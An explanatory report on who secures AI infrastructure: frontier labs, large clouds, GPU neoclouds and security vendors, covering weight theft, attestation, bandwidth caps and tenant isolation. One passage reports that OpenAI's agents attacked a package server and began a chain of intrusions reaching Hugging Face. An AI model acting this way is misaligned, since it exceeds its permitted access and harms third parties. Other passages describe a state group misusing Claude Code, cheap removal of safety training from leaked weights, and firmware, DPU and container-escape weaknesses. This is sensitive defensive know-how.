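# Who builds security for AI: labs, cloud providers, specialised GPU clouds and start-ups

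## The companies, the layers and the trust between them

AI security means protecting AI models, the data they handle and the machines they run on against theft, tampering and misuse. It also means protecting outsiders from AI systems. The work ranges from guarding a data-centre gate to limiting what an AI assistant may do with a customer's email, and no single company controls all of it. Four kinds of company do most of the work: the laboratories that train the most capable models, the large general-purpose clouds, a newer group of clouds that rent out AI chips, and specialised security firms. Most of these companies depend on one chip maker, NVIDIA.

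### What each company owns and could lose

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and sell access to them by subscription or by use. A lab's chief asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic has warned investors that hackers working for states, or insiders, could gain access to its models and its users' personal data, and that an attacker might take a job there under a false identity.

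The large cloud providers, also called hyperscalers, own data centres around the world and rent out all kinds of computing. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud held 26%, 19% and 16% of a market worth $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI accounts for only about a third of that market, so a flaw in the shared infrastructure can also harm customers who buy no AI services.

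A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, Nebius or Lambda, mainly rents out GPUs, the processors on which most AI work runs. Neoclouds grow fast on borrowed money and a few very large contracts. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS* puts CoreWeave's latest quarterly revenue at $3.66 billion and Nebius's at $981 million. CoreWeave pays for expansion partly with loans backed by customer contracts, and Nebius has a five-year deal with Meta worth $12 billion. If a breach led one such customer to leave, it would hurt the neocloud's lenders as well.

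Security companies own software and expertise rather than data centres. They include start-ups and established firms, and their reputation is most of what they have to lose. CrowdStrike's *Securing the Generative AI Boom* (2023) describes an early case of a specialised GPU cloud buying security from another company. CoreWeave used CrowdStrike's software to protect its own infrastructure and its customers' work.

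NVIDIA supplies GPUs, network hardware, the software that drives the chips, and a service that checks whether a chip is genuine and correctly set up. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which gives them and some of their customers an alternative to NVIDIA's.

The categories overlap. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it in AI, and 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through their clouds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, also trains competing models, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from it. A lab in this position keeps its most valuable property on a competitor's machines, though the conflict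 of interest that Anthropic describes to investors concerns its access to computing power, not theft.

### The layers, from the building up

The bottom layer is the building, with its power, cooling and guards. Large clouds often run their own buildings. Neoclouds combine their own sites with colocation, meaning space in somebody else's data centre. CoreWeave had roughly 51 facilities in August 2026 and was adding more by both routes, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs NBIS vs IREN*. Nebius fell behind schedule at a New Jersey site after the site's operator, DataOne, wound down temporary power early. Labs are getting involved in this layer too. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists among Anthropic's commitments a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf.

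The next layer is the chips and their firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation of that system. Chip and server makers write the firmware, and the host (the company that operates the machines) usually installs the updates. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the US standards institute NIST, rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. They single out the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server's main board. The host's administrators can use it to restart the machine, change its start-up settings and load new firmware, whatever operating system the customer has installed.

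The host normally runs the network and storage as well. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results over the network, and the storage holds the training data and saved copies of the weights.

Orchestration software, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, decides which job runs on which machine. Either the host or the lab may run it, and the point of handover varies between neoclouds. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, describes CoreWeave as renting out bare metal (whole physical servers with no virtual machine layer), while Nebius and Crusoe keep that layer. Hosts also share much of their software at this level. In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that let a program break out of its container, the sealed package it runs in. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a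 flaw in such a popular component affects customers whichever cloud they use.

The lab is responsible for the model's weights, training and built-in safeguards. The lab's customer or a software company builds the next layer up, the application, by connecting the model to documents, databases and users. An agent is an application that can also act, for instance by running code or calling other services, and the customer usually decides which tools it gets. Guo and Tomlinson class agents as potential "insiders", alongside employees and contractors, because agents act on their own inside the system.

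### The ordinary division of duties

Cloud companies publish a shared responsibility model, a written division of security duties between provider and customer. The division depends on what the customer buys. In Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a customer who rents machines is responsible for the operating system, the applications, the network controls it sets up and its data, while the provider secures the building, the network hardware and the physical servers. On a managed platform, the provider also secures the operating system and the environment in which programs run. If the customer buys a finished service, the provider secures the application too. The customer is always responsible for its data, user accounts, devices and settings.

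Microsoft applies the same scheme to AI. It secures the environment where the model runs and supplies basic safety controls, both for platforms that customers build on, such as Azure AI Foundry, and for finished products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The customer decides who may use the system and what data it may reach. Microsoft also leaves the customer to deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. This is difficult for a customer who can filter inputs and restrict access but cannot retrain the model.

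CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* divides security duties in a similar way for a neocloud. The client is responsible for its software, its data and any operating system it installs on a virtual server, while CoreWeave is responsible for the physical sites, the network, the computing hardware and the platform. CoreWeave defines the "end user" as the client's own customer, but it divides the duties only between the client and itself. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for the company's partner clouds, does assign duties to the end user. The operator runs everything from the building up to the orchestration software, the tenant (the customer whose work runs on the machines) manages the application software it develops, and the end user is responsible for the security of the application. Because the tenant and the end user both have duties for the same application,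 they could easily dispute which of them was responsible after a breach.

### Why two parties became three

The parties can agree on who patches what and still have reason to fear one another, and AI gives them more reason. In an ordinary cloud, the main secret is the customer's data, and the customer worries about the host. A rented model is a second secret, which belongs to neither the user nor the company running the machines. Ordinary encryption protects the data and the model in storage and on the network, but the machine has to decrypt them in memory to use them.

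Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want to keep their data and applications private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators have to defend the data centre against malicious code and attacks from their own tenants.

*Confidential Computing for AI*, an NVIDIA white paper cited by Guo and Tomlinson, says that the model owner distrusts the host's administrators, the host distrusts the tenants' code, and the data owner distrusts both the host and the model owner. NVIDIA sells the remedy it proposes, confidential computing, which runs the work inside hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Despite NVIDIA's commercial interest, its description matches the threats that Guo and Tomlinson list elsewhere in their draft: insider theft, leaks between tenants, and programs that break out onto the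 host. But it leaves out the chip maker, which all three parties have to trust once they adopt confidential computing.

### A lab, a neocloud and a bank

A lab might rent servers from a neocloud, load its model onto them and sell a bank access to the model for reading loan applications. Labs do make such arrangements with neoclouds. Cape Fear Advisors cite a multi-year deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion. In the example, the lab is the neocloud's tenant, and the bank is the lab's customer but has no contract with the neocloud.

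A bank sends an encrypted loan file to the lab's gateway, where the lab's software decrypts it. The text then enters the memory of a GPU that already holds the model's weights. Unless the hardware prevents it, somebody with enough control over the server could read both the text and the weights. The table shows each party's position before anyone adds special protection.

| Party | Could steal or see | Could break | Must take on trust |
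|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The bank's loan files and the model's answers | The neocloud's machines, with hostile or faulty code; the bank's service, by changing or withdrawing the model | That the neocloud's staff do not copy the weights, and that the firmware is clean |
| Neocloud | The weights, and the bank's data while the model works on it | The service, by refusing to run it or shutting it down | That the lab's code will not attack the host or its other tenants |
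| Bank | A rough copy of the model, by collecting enough answers to train another | The service, by flooding it with costly requests | That neither company reads or keeps its data, and that the right model is answering |

The copying described in the bank's row, known as distillation, needs no access to the machines, so even the bank, which looks like the weakest party, could do it. To catch it, Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' queries together with the model's answers. In this example, those logs would contain the bank's loan files, so protecting the lab's model would create another copy of data the bank wanted kept private.

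The neocloud's other customers are also a security risk. If nobody clears a GPU's memory after a job, the next tenant may find remnants of a loan file. A previous tenant with full control of a bare-metal server may have left malicious code in the firmware, where the lab would have trouble finding it. The lab also can't count on hearing about every flaw, because the Atlantic Council finds that cloud providers do not fully disclose weaknesses in their services that they can fix without customer action.

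### Features, protocols, standards and certificates

The neocloud can offer the lab and the bank several kinds of reassurance, which are not interchangeable. One kind is a security feature, which is built into a product. CoreWeave, for example, runs its network, storage and security functions on data processing units (DPUs), small computers on the network card that are separate from the hardware running the customer's work.

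This example depends on attestation, a protocol in which hardware issues a signed report of the firmware and software a machine is running. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version in which the lab's model arrives at the server encrypted. Software inside the protected memory collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to an outside key service. The key service has a verifier compare the evidence with known good values, and the verifier may pass the GPU's part to NVIDIA for checking. The key service releases the key that decrypts the model only if everything matches.

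A standard is a published set of requirements or practices, such as ISO 27001 for managing information security. The existence of a standard does not show that any particular company meets it. Guo and Tomlinson report that there are no established standards specifically for AI data-centre security yet.

A certification records an outside assessor's finding that a company meets a standard. In *The Bar CISOs Should Set for AI Infrastructure*, addressed to chief information security officers, CoreWeave claims a current SOC 2 Type II certification for its bare-metal and Kubernetes services, though SOC 2 is strictly an auditor's report on how a company's controls worked over a period. For ISO 27001 and two related standards, it claims only "alignment", which a company can declare without any assessor. Even a real certificate would not show the bank whether a particular server had clean firmware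 this morning. Attestation is meant to check that, though it reveals little about how the neocloud hires staff or secures its buildings.

### Who should do the work

Labs can argue that the owner of the weights should control and check the machines itself. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* includes a product based on this idea, "confidential bare-metal", in which the lab operates and verifies dedicated servers without having to trust the infrastructure provider.

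Hosting companies say security should be built into the infrastructure before customers use it. CoreWeave says a misconfiguration cannot weaken its tenant boundary because the boundary sits in separate hardware. That is a bold claim, since network cards also run firmware, and Guo and Tomlinson list them among the components that attackers can target beneath the operating system.

Independent specialists argue that neither side should vouch for itself. In *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security*, SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the GPU cloud ratings, gives customers a free tool that compares the software on a rented cluster with versions known to be vulnerable. The firm concedes that the tool covers only a small part of a provider's security. Other specialists sell protection. Fortanix promises that no administrator or cloud operator can reach a customer's data or models, even while they are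 in use. This is a vendor's claim, and the protection depends on chips from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD.

Much of the disagreement is about whether hardware can shut the host out. If it can, a lab may rent from almost anyone, because the host's trustworthiness matters less. Otherwise, the lab has to care who employs the administrators and whether the market rewards careful hosts. Evidence is mixed on whether it does. The Atlantic Council warns that the shortage of AI computing may lead buyers to put quick access ahead of security. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), predicts that business and government buyers will be more risk-averse, which would favour a host that sells to banks.

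The companies also compete to write the protocols and standards, because a company that writes the rules can fit them to its own products. If a loan file leaks, blame may be hard to assign, because the bank, the lab and the neocloud may each be able to show that they did everything on their own list.

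## The case for labs doing their own security

A lab cannot take back a copied model, whereas a neocloud can rebuild its servers after a break-in. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards cheaply. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey describes how his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Jeffrey worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. If his result carries over to stronger models, a lab can rely on the refusals it trains into a model only while the weights stay secret.

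Labs also know more than their hosts about which models are dangerous. A host can see how hard its chips are working, while the lab tests what the model can do and can look for misuse in users' requests. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a case from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack roughly 30 targets, a few of them successfully. A company that only rented out the GPUs would have had little chance of spotting this. But Anthropic concedes to investors that its checks on customers vary with how they buy access, which matters because so much of its business goes through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

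A lab with many hosts is also the only company present at all of them. Jeffrey gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose plans Chinese hackers stole by breaking into less secure contractors and using that access to reach others. A lab could conclude that the owner of the weights should set one standard for every site, though this may not be enough, since the US government also had strong reasons to protect the F-35 and could not make all its suppliers secure.

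### Rivals as hosts

Labs need so much computing power that they rent it from competitors. In May 2026 SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, to Anthropic within the month. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic needed the capacity quickly because it had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at a rate that would multiply them by 80 in a year.

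Axios also reported that SpaceX's own AI lab would keep running on a separate supercomputer, Colossus II. But two weeks later SpaceX wrote in its prospectus, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), that Anthropic's agreements covered capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, and that SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Anthropic's models could therefore run at the same site where a rival was training its next model.

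Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Later agreements raised the ceiling to $120.5 billion, and Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's estimate of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The first non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, and after that either company can leave with 90 days' notice. A lab that has to leave would have three months to find and check another host, move its models there and make sure no copies remained on the old machines.

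Google has made a similar deal. Fortune (2026) reports that it will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, and Memphis Flyer reports that the contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029. According to The Next Web, Google called this bridge capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. So even a company that runs one of the world's largest clouds and designs its own chips has had to rent from a competitor. The contract lets Google keep ownership of its AI models, which would help it in court but does not stop anybody from copying the model files.

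Some of Anthropic's other hosts are also its rivals. The figures for most of the commitments below are the Wall Street Journal's, as quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi.

| Host | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Competing models |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes |
| Google | $111 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Yes |
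| Microsoft | $31 billion | Yes |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion, to 2033 and 2034 | No, they mainly rent out chips |

About four-fifths of this money would go to companies with competing models. None of the coverage suggests that SpaceX or any other host has looked inside a tenant's model, and a host caught doing so would lose a great deal. One customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* quotes Elon Musk as saying in November 2026 that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, about six times the capacity SpaceX had running at the end of September. Anthropic has not announced such a contract.

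Anthropic has also started to develop its own data centres. In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in sites in Texas and New York, which it is developing with Fluidstack, a British data-centre company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) calls it the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through a cloud partner. Anthropic said the design focused on efficiency, so the project is weak evidence that security drove the decision, although a site with one tenant does avoid the risk of sharing a building with other customers. Fluidstack (2025) expected the project to create about 800 permanent jobs, and somebody still has to vet the people who fill them.

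Under a newer strategy called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities. International Business Times UK reports that other companies operate those facilities on Anthropic's behalf. The lab gains control of the hardware, but the operators' employees still have physical access to the facilities.

### What labs demand of hosts and of their own staff

In rented data centres, frontier labs take bare-metal clusters, insist on "zero trust" and generally give the host's staff read-only access, according to SemiAnalysis. On bare metal, there is no virtual machine layer through which the host's administrators could read the lab's memory. Zero trust means checking the identity and permissions of every person and program for each request, even inside the network. With read-only access, a technician can see that a GPU is failing but cannot change how the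 system works.

While testing neoclouds in 2026, SemiAnalysis found that one provider had a single key that gave root access, meaning complete control, to every server in a cluster. The key needed no password, so anyone who stole it could have taken over all the machines.

Other controls apply to the lab's own staff. Anthropic put several in place in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, including a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. CBS News reports that Anthropic also worries that outsiders may pressure its employees to hand over secrets. With about 5,300 employees in September 2026, it can't rely on knowing everybody. Under the two-person rule, an attacker needs two accomplices, or control of the software that records the approvals. The rule doesn't stop a host's technician who can reach the server by another route.

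Anthropic also introduced allowlisting, which lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list, so a malicious program that arrives by email will not start. Allowlisting gives much less protection when the attacker misuses something on the list. OpenAI's agents began the chain of intrusions that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 by attacking a package server that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

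### Slowing the data on its way out

Anthropic's 2025 measures included early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a cap makes use of the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 1 gigabit per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
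- At 10 megabits per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

At the higher speed, a thief could copy the model within hours. At the lower, capped speed, the thief would have to use the whole connection for more than a week without anyone noticing. A thief who used only 1% of the capped connection to avoid notice would need about two and a half years, by which time the model would be out of date.

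Ordinary text fits fairly easily under the cap of ten megabits per second. That is 1.25 million bytes a second, or roughly 300,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at four bytes each. Before connection overhead, this is enough to send answers to about 6,000 people at 50 tokens a second each. Images and video would need much more bandwidth.

Attackers can halve the file by storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight, which cuts the copying time to about 4.6 days, though the model loses some quality. If they instead split the original file across ten connections, each with the same cap, copying takes 22 hours, so the lab has to limit the total transfer rate as well as the rate of each connection.

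A limit on outbound bandwidth does little to protect small files. Ten megabytes of training code or research notes would leave in eight seconds. Nor does the limit stop a customer from distilling the model through normal use, or a technician from carrying out a storage drive. Unless the lab is willing to wait nine days each time it sends a new model to its hosts, it has to lift the limit, and each such exception gives an attacker a faster way to copy data out.

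Rented machines also raise the question of who enforces the limit. An intruder with root access can disable a limit that runs in the server's operating system. A limit in the network card or the switch is harder to reach, but the host usually runs that equipment, so the lab would still have to trust the host, which it was trying to avoid.

### Promises, and requests to other companies

Labs publish policies that tie the strength of their security to what a model can do. Anthropic first applied the stricter security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard was meant to stop criminals and other groups without state backing. The policy then required Anthropic to document how a model would meet the standard even on a partner's machines with different safeguards.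 But days before applying the standard, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders, one of the threats the company now describes to investors.

OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 promised sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and safeguards during development for a model with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended a level of protection for each dangerous capability, matched to RAND's scale for securing model weights. This gave outsiders a clearer standard to check against, though a recommendation is less binding than a promise.

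In these 2025 policies, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they might relax their requirements if another developer went ahead without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them. A lab can argue that its own restraint achieves little if a less careful competitor releases an equally dangerous model. That argument is weaker for protections against theft, because a lab's weights are worth protecting whatever its competitors do.

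The labs have also asked other companies for things they cannot build alone. In May 2024 OpenAI called for AI chips that can prove their identity and for weights that stay encrypted until they reach an authorised chip. It asked for stronger isolation between tenants and for networks that can keep AI systems apart from untrusted ones. It also wanted buildings to have tighter access control, constant monitoring and restrictions on carrying storage devices in and out. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design in June 2025 for running models with confidential computing. In making such requests, the labs acknowledge that their own controls do not extend to equipment that chip makers design and hosts operate.

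### How far a lab can be trusted to protect itself

Critics of the labs' case point first to the race between labs. Jeffrey accepts that labs want to keep their weights from being stolen. He argues that this gives them reason to pay for protection against criminals, and perhaps against weaker states, but not against the most capable ones. He guessed that full protection might take a third of an AI company's budget, and cited a RAND estimate that the necessary research could take five years. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that did not.

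Those figures were guesses, and labs have changed a lot since. Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by the time Jeffrey spoke. By June 2026 the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi, so it could now afford protection that it once couldn't. Jeffrey's worry about competition still applies, because a rich lab can lose ground to a rival that spends its money on more chips. Anthropic tells investors that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. A lab short of computing power may also have little time to inspect a new host. Under the SpaceX deal, Anthropic was to receive more than 220,000 GPUs within a month.

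A lab also decides for itself how dangerous its model is, what protection the model needs and whether it has done enough, and each answer affects how soon it can sell the model. Anthropic tells investors that these are judgement calls and that it may get them wrong. Labs do not always notice when their controls have failed. According to SemiAnalysis' timeline of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI discovered on 19 July 2026 what its agents had been doing, six days after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

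Anthropic's answer is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. thezvi reads the prospectus as a firm commitment to that, but finds that Anthropic will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Embedded evaluators could check whether the two-person rule works in practice, which outsiders cannot do by reading a published policy. They would also need access to the hosts' sites to check the machines that hold the weights.

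The hardware is the most difficult part for a lab to take responsibility for. Many hosts run their firewalls and the barriers between customers on the DPUs in their network cards. SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs by default trust whoever administers the server, which on bare metal is the tenant. In early checks at a handful of providers, it found at least one server with an open link from the tenant's side into the card. A tenant could use such a link to install new software on the card that would remain after the host wiped the server for the next customer.

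If a tenant tampers with a server's network card and the next customer is a lab, the lab's traffic will pass through that card. Labs add to this risk by preferring bare metal, which gives each tenant enough control to tamper with the card. It is up to the host to turn on NVIDIA's stricter mode, which shuts the server out of the card, and to reload the card's software and firmware between customers, as SemiAnalysis advises.

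A large lab can reply that it does not need to run the equipment if it can dictate how the host runs it. SemiAnalysis says the security chiefs of newer AI labs are joining their companies' negotiations with hosts, and a customer that provides a third of a host's revenue can ask for almost anything. But a lab that is desperate for chips is less able to turn down a host that refuses its requests. A small lab renting a few hundred GPUs has hardly any bargaining power and mostly has to accept the host's existing security.

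## The case for hosts building security in: large clouds and neoclouds

Customers with little bargaining power have the most to gain when the host builds good security into its machines before renting them out. The host controls the layers beneath the customer's software. The customer's operating system relies on the firmware for information about the hardware, so it may not detect tampering with the firmware.

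The host can also repair a shared layer once for all its customers, from small labs to large banks. AWS designed Nitro, the system beneath its customers' machines, to be updated without interrupting their work. Google can revoke a faulty firmware version across all its data centres, so that its machines reject it (Google, 2024).

A mistake in a shared layer also affects everyone who uses it. In 2023, attackers compromised Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online, and a US government review board later recommended that cloud providers disclose flaws in their services. According to the Atlantic Council, Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would publish critical flaws, but each company decides which of its flaws are critical.

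### How large clouds take control off the tenant's machine

Clouds have long used a hypervisor, a program that divides one server into several virtual machines. In the older design, a privileged management system ran on the same processors as the virtual machines and handled storage, networking and administrators' commands. A tenant that broke out of its virtual machine could attack the management system directly, and an administrator logged into that system might read tenants' memory. The large clouds have moved much of this management work onto separate chips of their own design.

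AWS (2024) describes Nitro as the basis of every server type it has launched on EC2, its main computing service, since the beginning of 2018. Each server has a main board, where the customer's work runs, and a set of Nitro cards with their own processors. When a customer starts a virtual machine:

1. EC2's control software sends a command to the Nitro Controller, the only card that accepts management commands from outside. The controller checks the sender's identity and permissions, and logs the request.
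2. The controller passes the command to the hypervisor over a private connection inside the server.
3. The hypervisor sets aside processor cores and memory for the virtual machine and connects it to the network and storage cards.
4. Those cards encrypt the stored data and, on newer servers, the network traffic. They hold the keys in their own protected memory, out of the main board's reach.

The hypervisor does little else. It has no command line, remote login or networking software, so attackers have less to exploit and administrators have nothing to log into. According to AWS, each virtual machine also has its processor cores to itself, so another virtual machine can't work out its secrets by timing a shared cache.

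AWS's *Passive communications design* describes another rule, under which Nitro components only answer commands from AWS's control systems and never open a connection to them. Even performance figures stay on the server until the control systems request them. AWS would therefore treat any attempt by the hypervisor to open a connection as a sign of a fault or a break-in.

A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, and the tenant has the whole main board. AWS keeps control through a private link from the Nitro Controller to the board's management controller, and through the Nitro Security Chip, which blocks any attempt to overwrite the board's firmware. According to Perspectives, a blog on cloud engineering, Nitro also compares a checksum (a short fingerprint) of each device's firmware with the correct value stored in the Security Chip. These controls let AWS give tenants a great deal of freedom.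 For example, the software company VMware runs its own hypervisor directly on AWS's bare-metal servers, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020).

Google's Titan chip sits between the memory that stores a server's start-up firmware and the components that load it, including the main processor. Titan measures the firmware and reports the result to Google's control systems, which keep the server out of service if the result doesn't match the expected one. Separate processors encrypt network and storage traffic. Google also designs its own motherboards and leaves off connectors that an intruder could use to plug in a device. For servers it buys from other manufacturers, Google's own processors relay the management traffic, so Google doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's login system.

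*Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) describes how Microsoft divides similar work among several parts. Azure Boost takes over networking and storage and separates control of a server from the customer's data. A secure control module holds the management controller and a chip that checks the platform's firmware. Microsoft says customers' work can't run on a server with Azure Boost unless its firmware and software pass these checks. Thousands of Azure servers go through restarts, repairs or reinstallation every day, according to Microsoft's *Platform integrity and security overview*, so the checks have to be routine.

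Microsoft also puts a small hardware security module, a tamper-resistant chip for encryption keys, in each new Azure server. Servers used to send requests over the network to a central group of such modules. The new chip is meant to keep the keys out of the server's memory, even while they are in use, so that a program that copied the whole memory would not find them.

The large clouds build their identity systems on this hardware. Google seals each machine's credentials to that machine's Titan chip, so an intruder who gains root access to one server can't use that server's credentials on another. Google also requires more than one person to approve administrative actions, similar to Anthropic's two-person rule for its model weights.

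Few companies can afford all this. AWS's share of the cloud market was about $44 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly twelve times CoreWeave's quarterly revenue, and Microsoft says it has 34,000 dedicated security engineers. AWS has also produced a mathematical proof that part of its hypervisor isolates virtual machines from each other. The proof is 330,000 lines long (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*).

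That proof concerns the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. Unlike tests, which try particular cases, a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists some of these assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler, which turns the source code into a running program, makes no errors. So far the proof covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and the engine runs only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. The engine doesn't protect labs that rent bare-metal GPU servers, because those servers have no hypervisor.

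Almost all these descriptions come from the companies that sell the systems, and both Wilson and Saidi are AWS vice presidents. Wilson reports that NCC Group, an outside security firm, reviewed Nitro's architecture in 2023 and confirmed AWS's claims about it. Such a review can find a weak design but can't guarantee that every later software update follows the design.

### What neoclouds offer instead

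Neoclouds can't match this spending, but they can argue that they have less to protect. Many of their customers rent whole servers. A tenant alone on a server has no neighbour who could break out of a virtual machine to reach its data, or infer that data from cache timings. *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds* (Gladney, 2026) describes neoclouds as renting out GPUs, often with only a thin layer of other services. A large cloud also runs databases, analytics tools and many other services, each with software and permissions that can fail.

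When a host provides less security, the customer has more work to do. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* (2026) lists the operating system, GPU drivers, data and model weights as the responsibility of a neocloud's bare-metal customer. Cisco also calls neoclouds' own security "minimal" and invites readers to contact it for something better, so its judgement may be biased, but the list is a fair description of bare metal. A frontier lab has the staff for these tasks and often prefers to do them, while a small company may leave its drivers unpatched for months.

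Even tenants with their own servers usually share a network, storage and management software with other tenants. Running these shared systems well takes experience, and the Atlantic Council warns that newer AI clouds may lack the mature security operations of the large providers.

CoreWeave has published the standard that it thinks it and every other AI cloud should meet. The standard has four parts:

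- **Automatic enforcement.** If a server's settings drift from the approved ones at 3 a.m., the platform corrects them without waiting for a person.
- **Continuous visibility.** Logs and settings flow into the security tools that the customer already uses.
- **Isolation in hardware.** The boundary around a customer's work runs on DPUs, which at CoreWeave are NVIDIA's BlueField-3 cards.
- **Evidence.** Buyers can see audit reports, test results and a written division of duties before they sign.

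CoreWeave cites projections that attackers in 2026 may exploit a new flaw within an hour of its discovery. It argues that no host can patch thousands of servers that fast, so other protections have to hold while the patch goes out. CoreWeave is describing its own product, and its standard is that of one of the largest neoclouds, with more money for security than most. Buyers may get more use from the questions it suggests asking any host, such as who is responsible for protecting model weights and whether cancelling a person's access takes effect on every machine within seconds.

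### How hosts keep tenants apart

Hosts that put several tenants on one server can use containers or virtual machines. Containers start faster, but all containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in the privileged software that starts containers, can give one tenant control of the whole machine.

SemiAnalysis traces the 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to a helper program that ran with full privileges just before each container started and took some of its settings from the container. An attacker could put a malicious file in the container and use one of those settings to make the helper load it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside it still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach other tenants. SemiAnalysis considers neither containers nor virtual machines adequate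 on their own, though it rates virtual machines as safer.

#### Control software

In Kubernetes, a central set of programs called the control plane receives commands, chooses servers for jobs and keeps a database of everything in the cluster. A host can let tenants share one control plane and divide it into namespaces, which are labelled sections with separate permissions. This is cheap, but one wrong permission may let a tenant see or change another's work.

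Giving each tenant its own control plane limits the effect of such a mistake. The open-source tool vCluster lets a host run many virtual control planes on the same equipment, but according to its documentation, hosts should pair each one with "private nodes", servers that only one tenant uses. Otherwise tenants' containers would still share a kernel, even though their control planes were separate.

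#### Networks

AI data centres have at least two networks to divide between tenants. The first carries ordinary traffic to and from the internet, usually over Ethernet. Hosts can keep tenants apart on it with VXLAN, which wraps each data packet in an outer packet marked with the number of the tenant's virtual network. The equipment at the far end unwraps the packet and delivers it only within that virtual network.

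In NVIDIA's design, the DPUs do this work. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* explains that each DPU card holds a separate routing table for every tenant network that uses its server. A routing table lists the destinations that traffic can reach, so a tenant's packets can't reach another tenant's machines if the table has no route to them.

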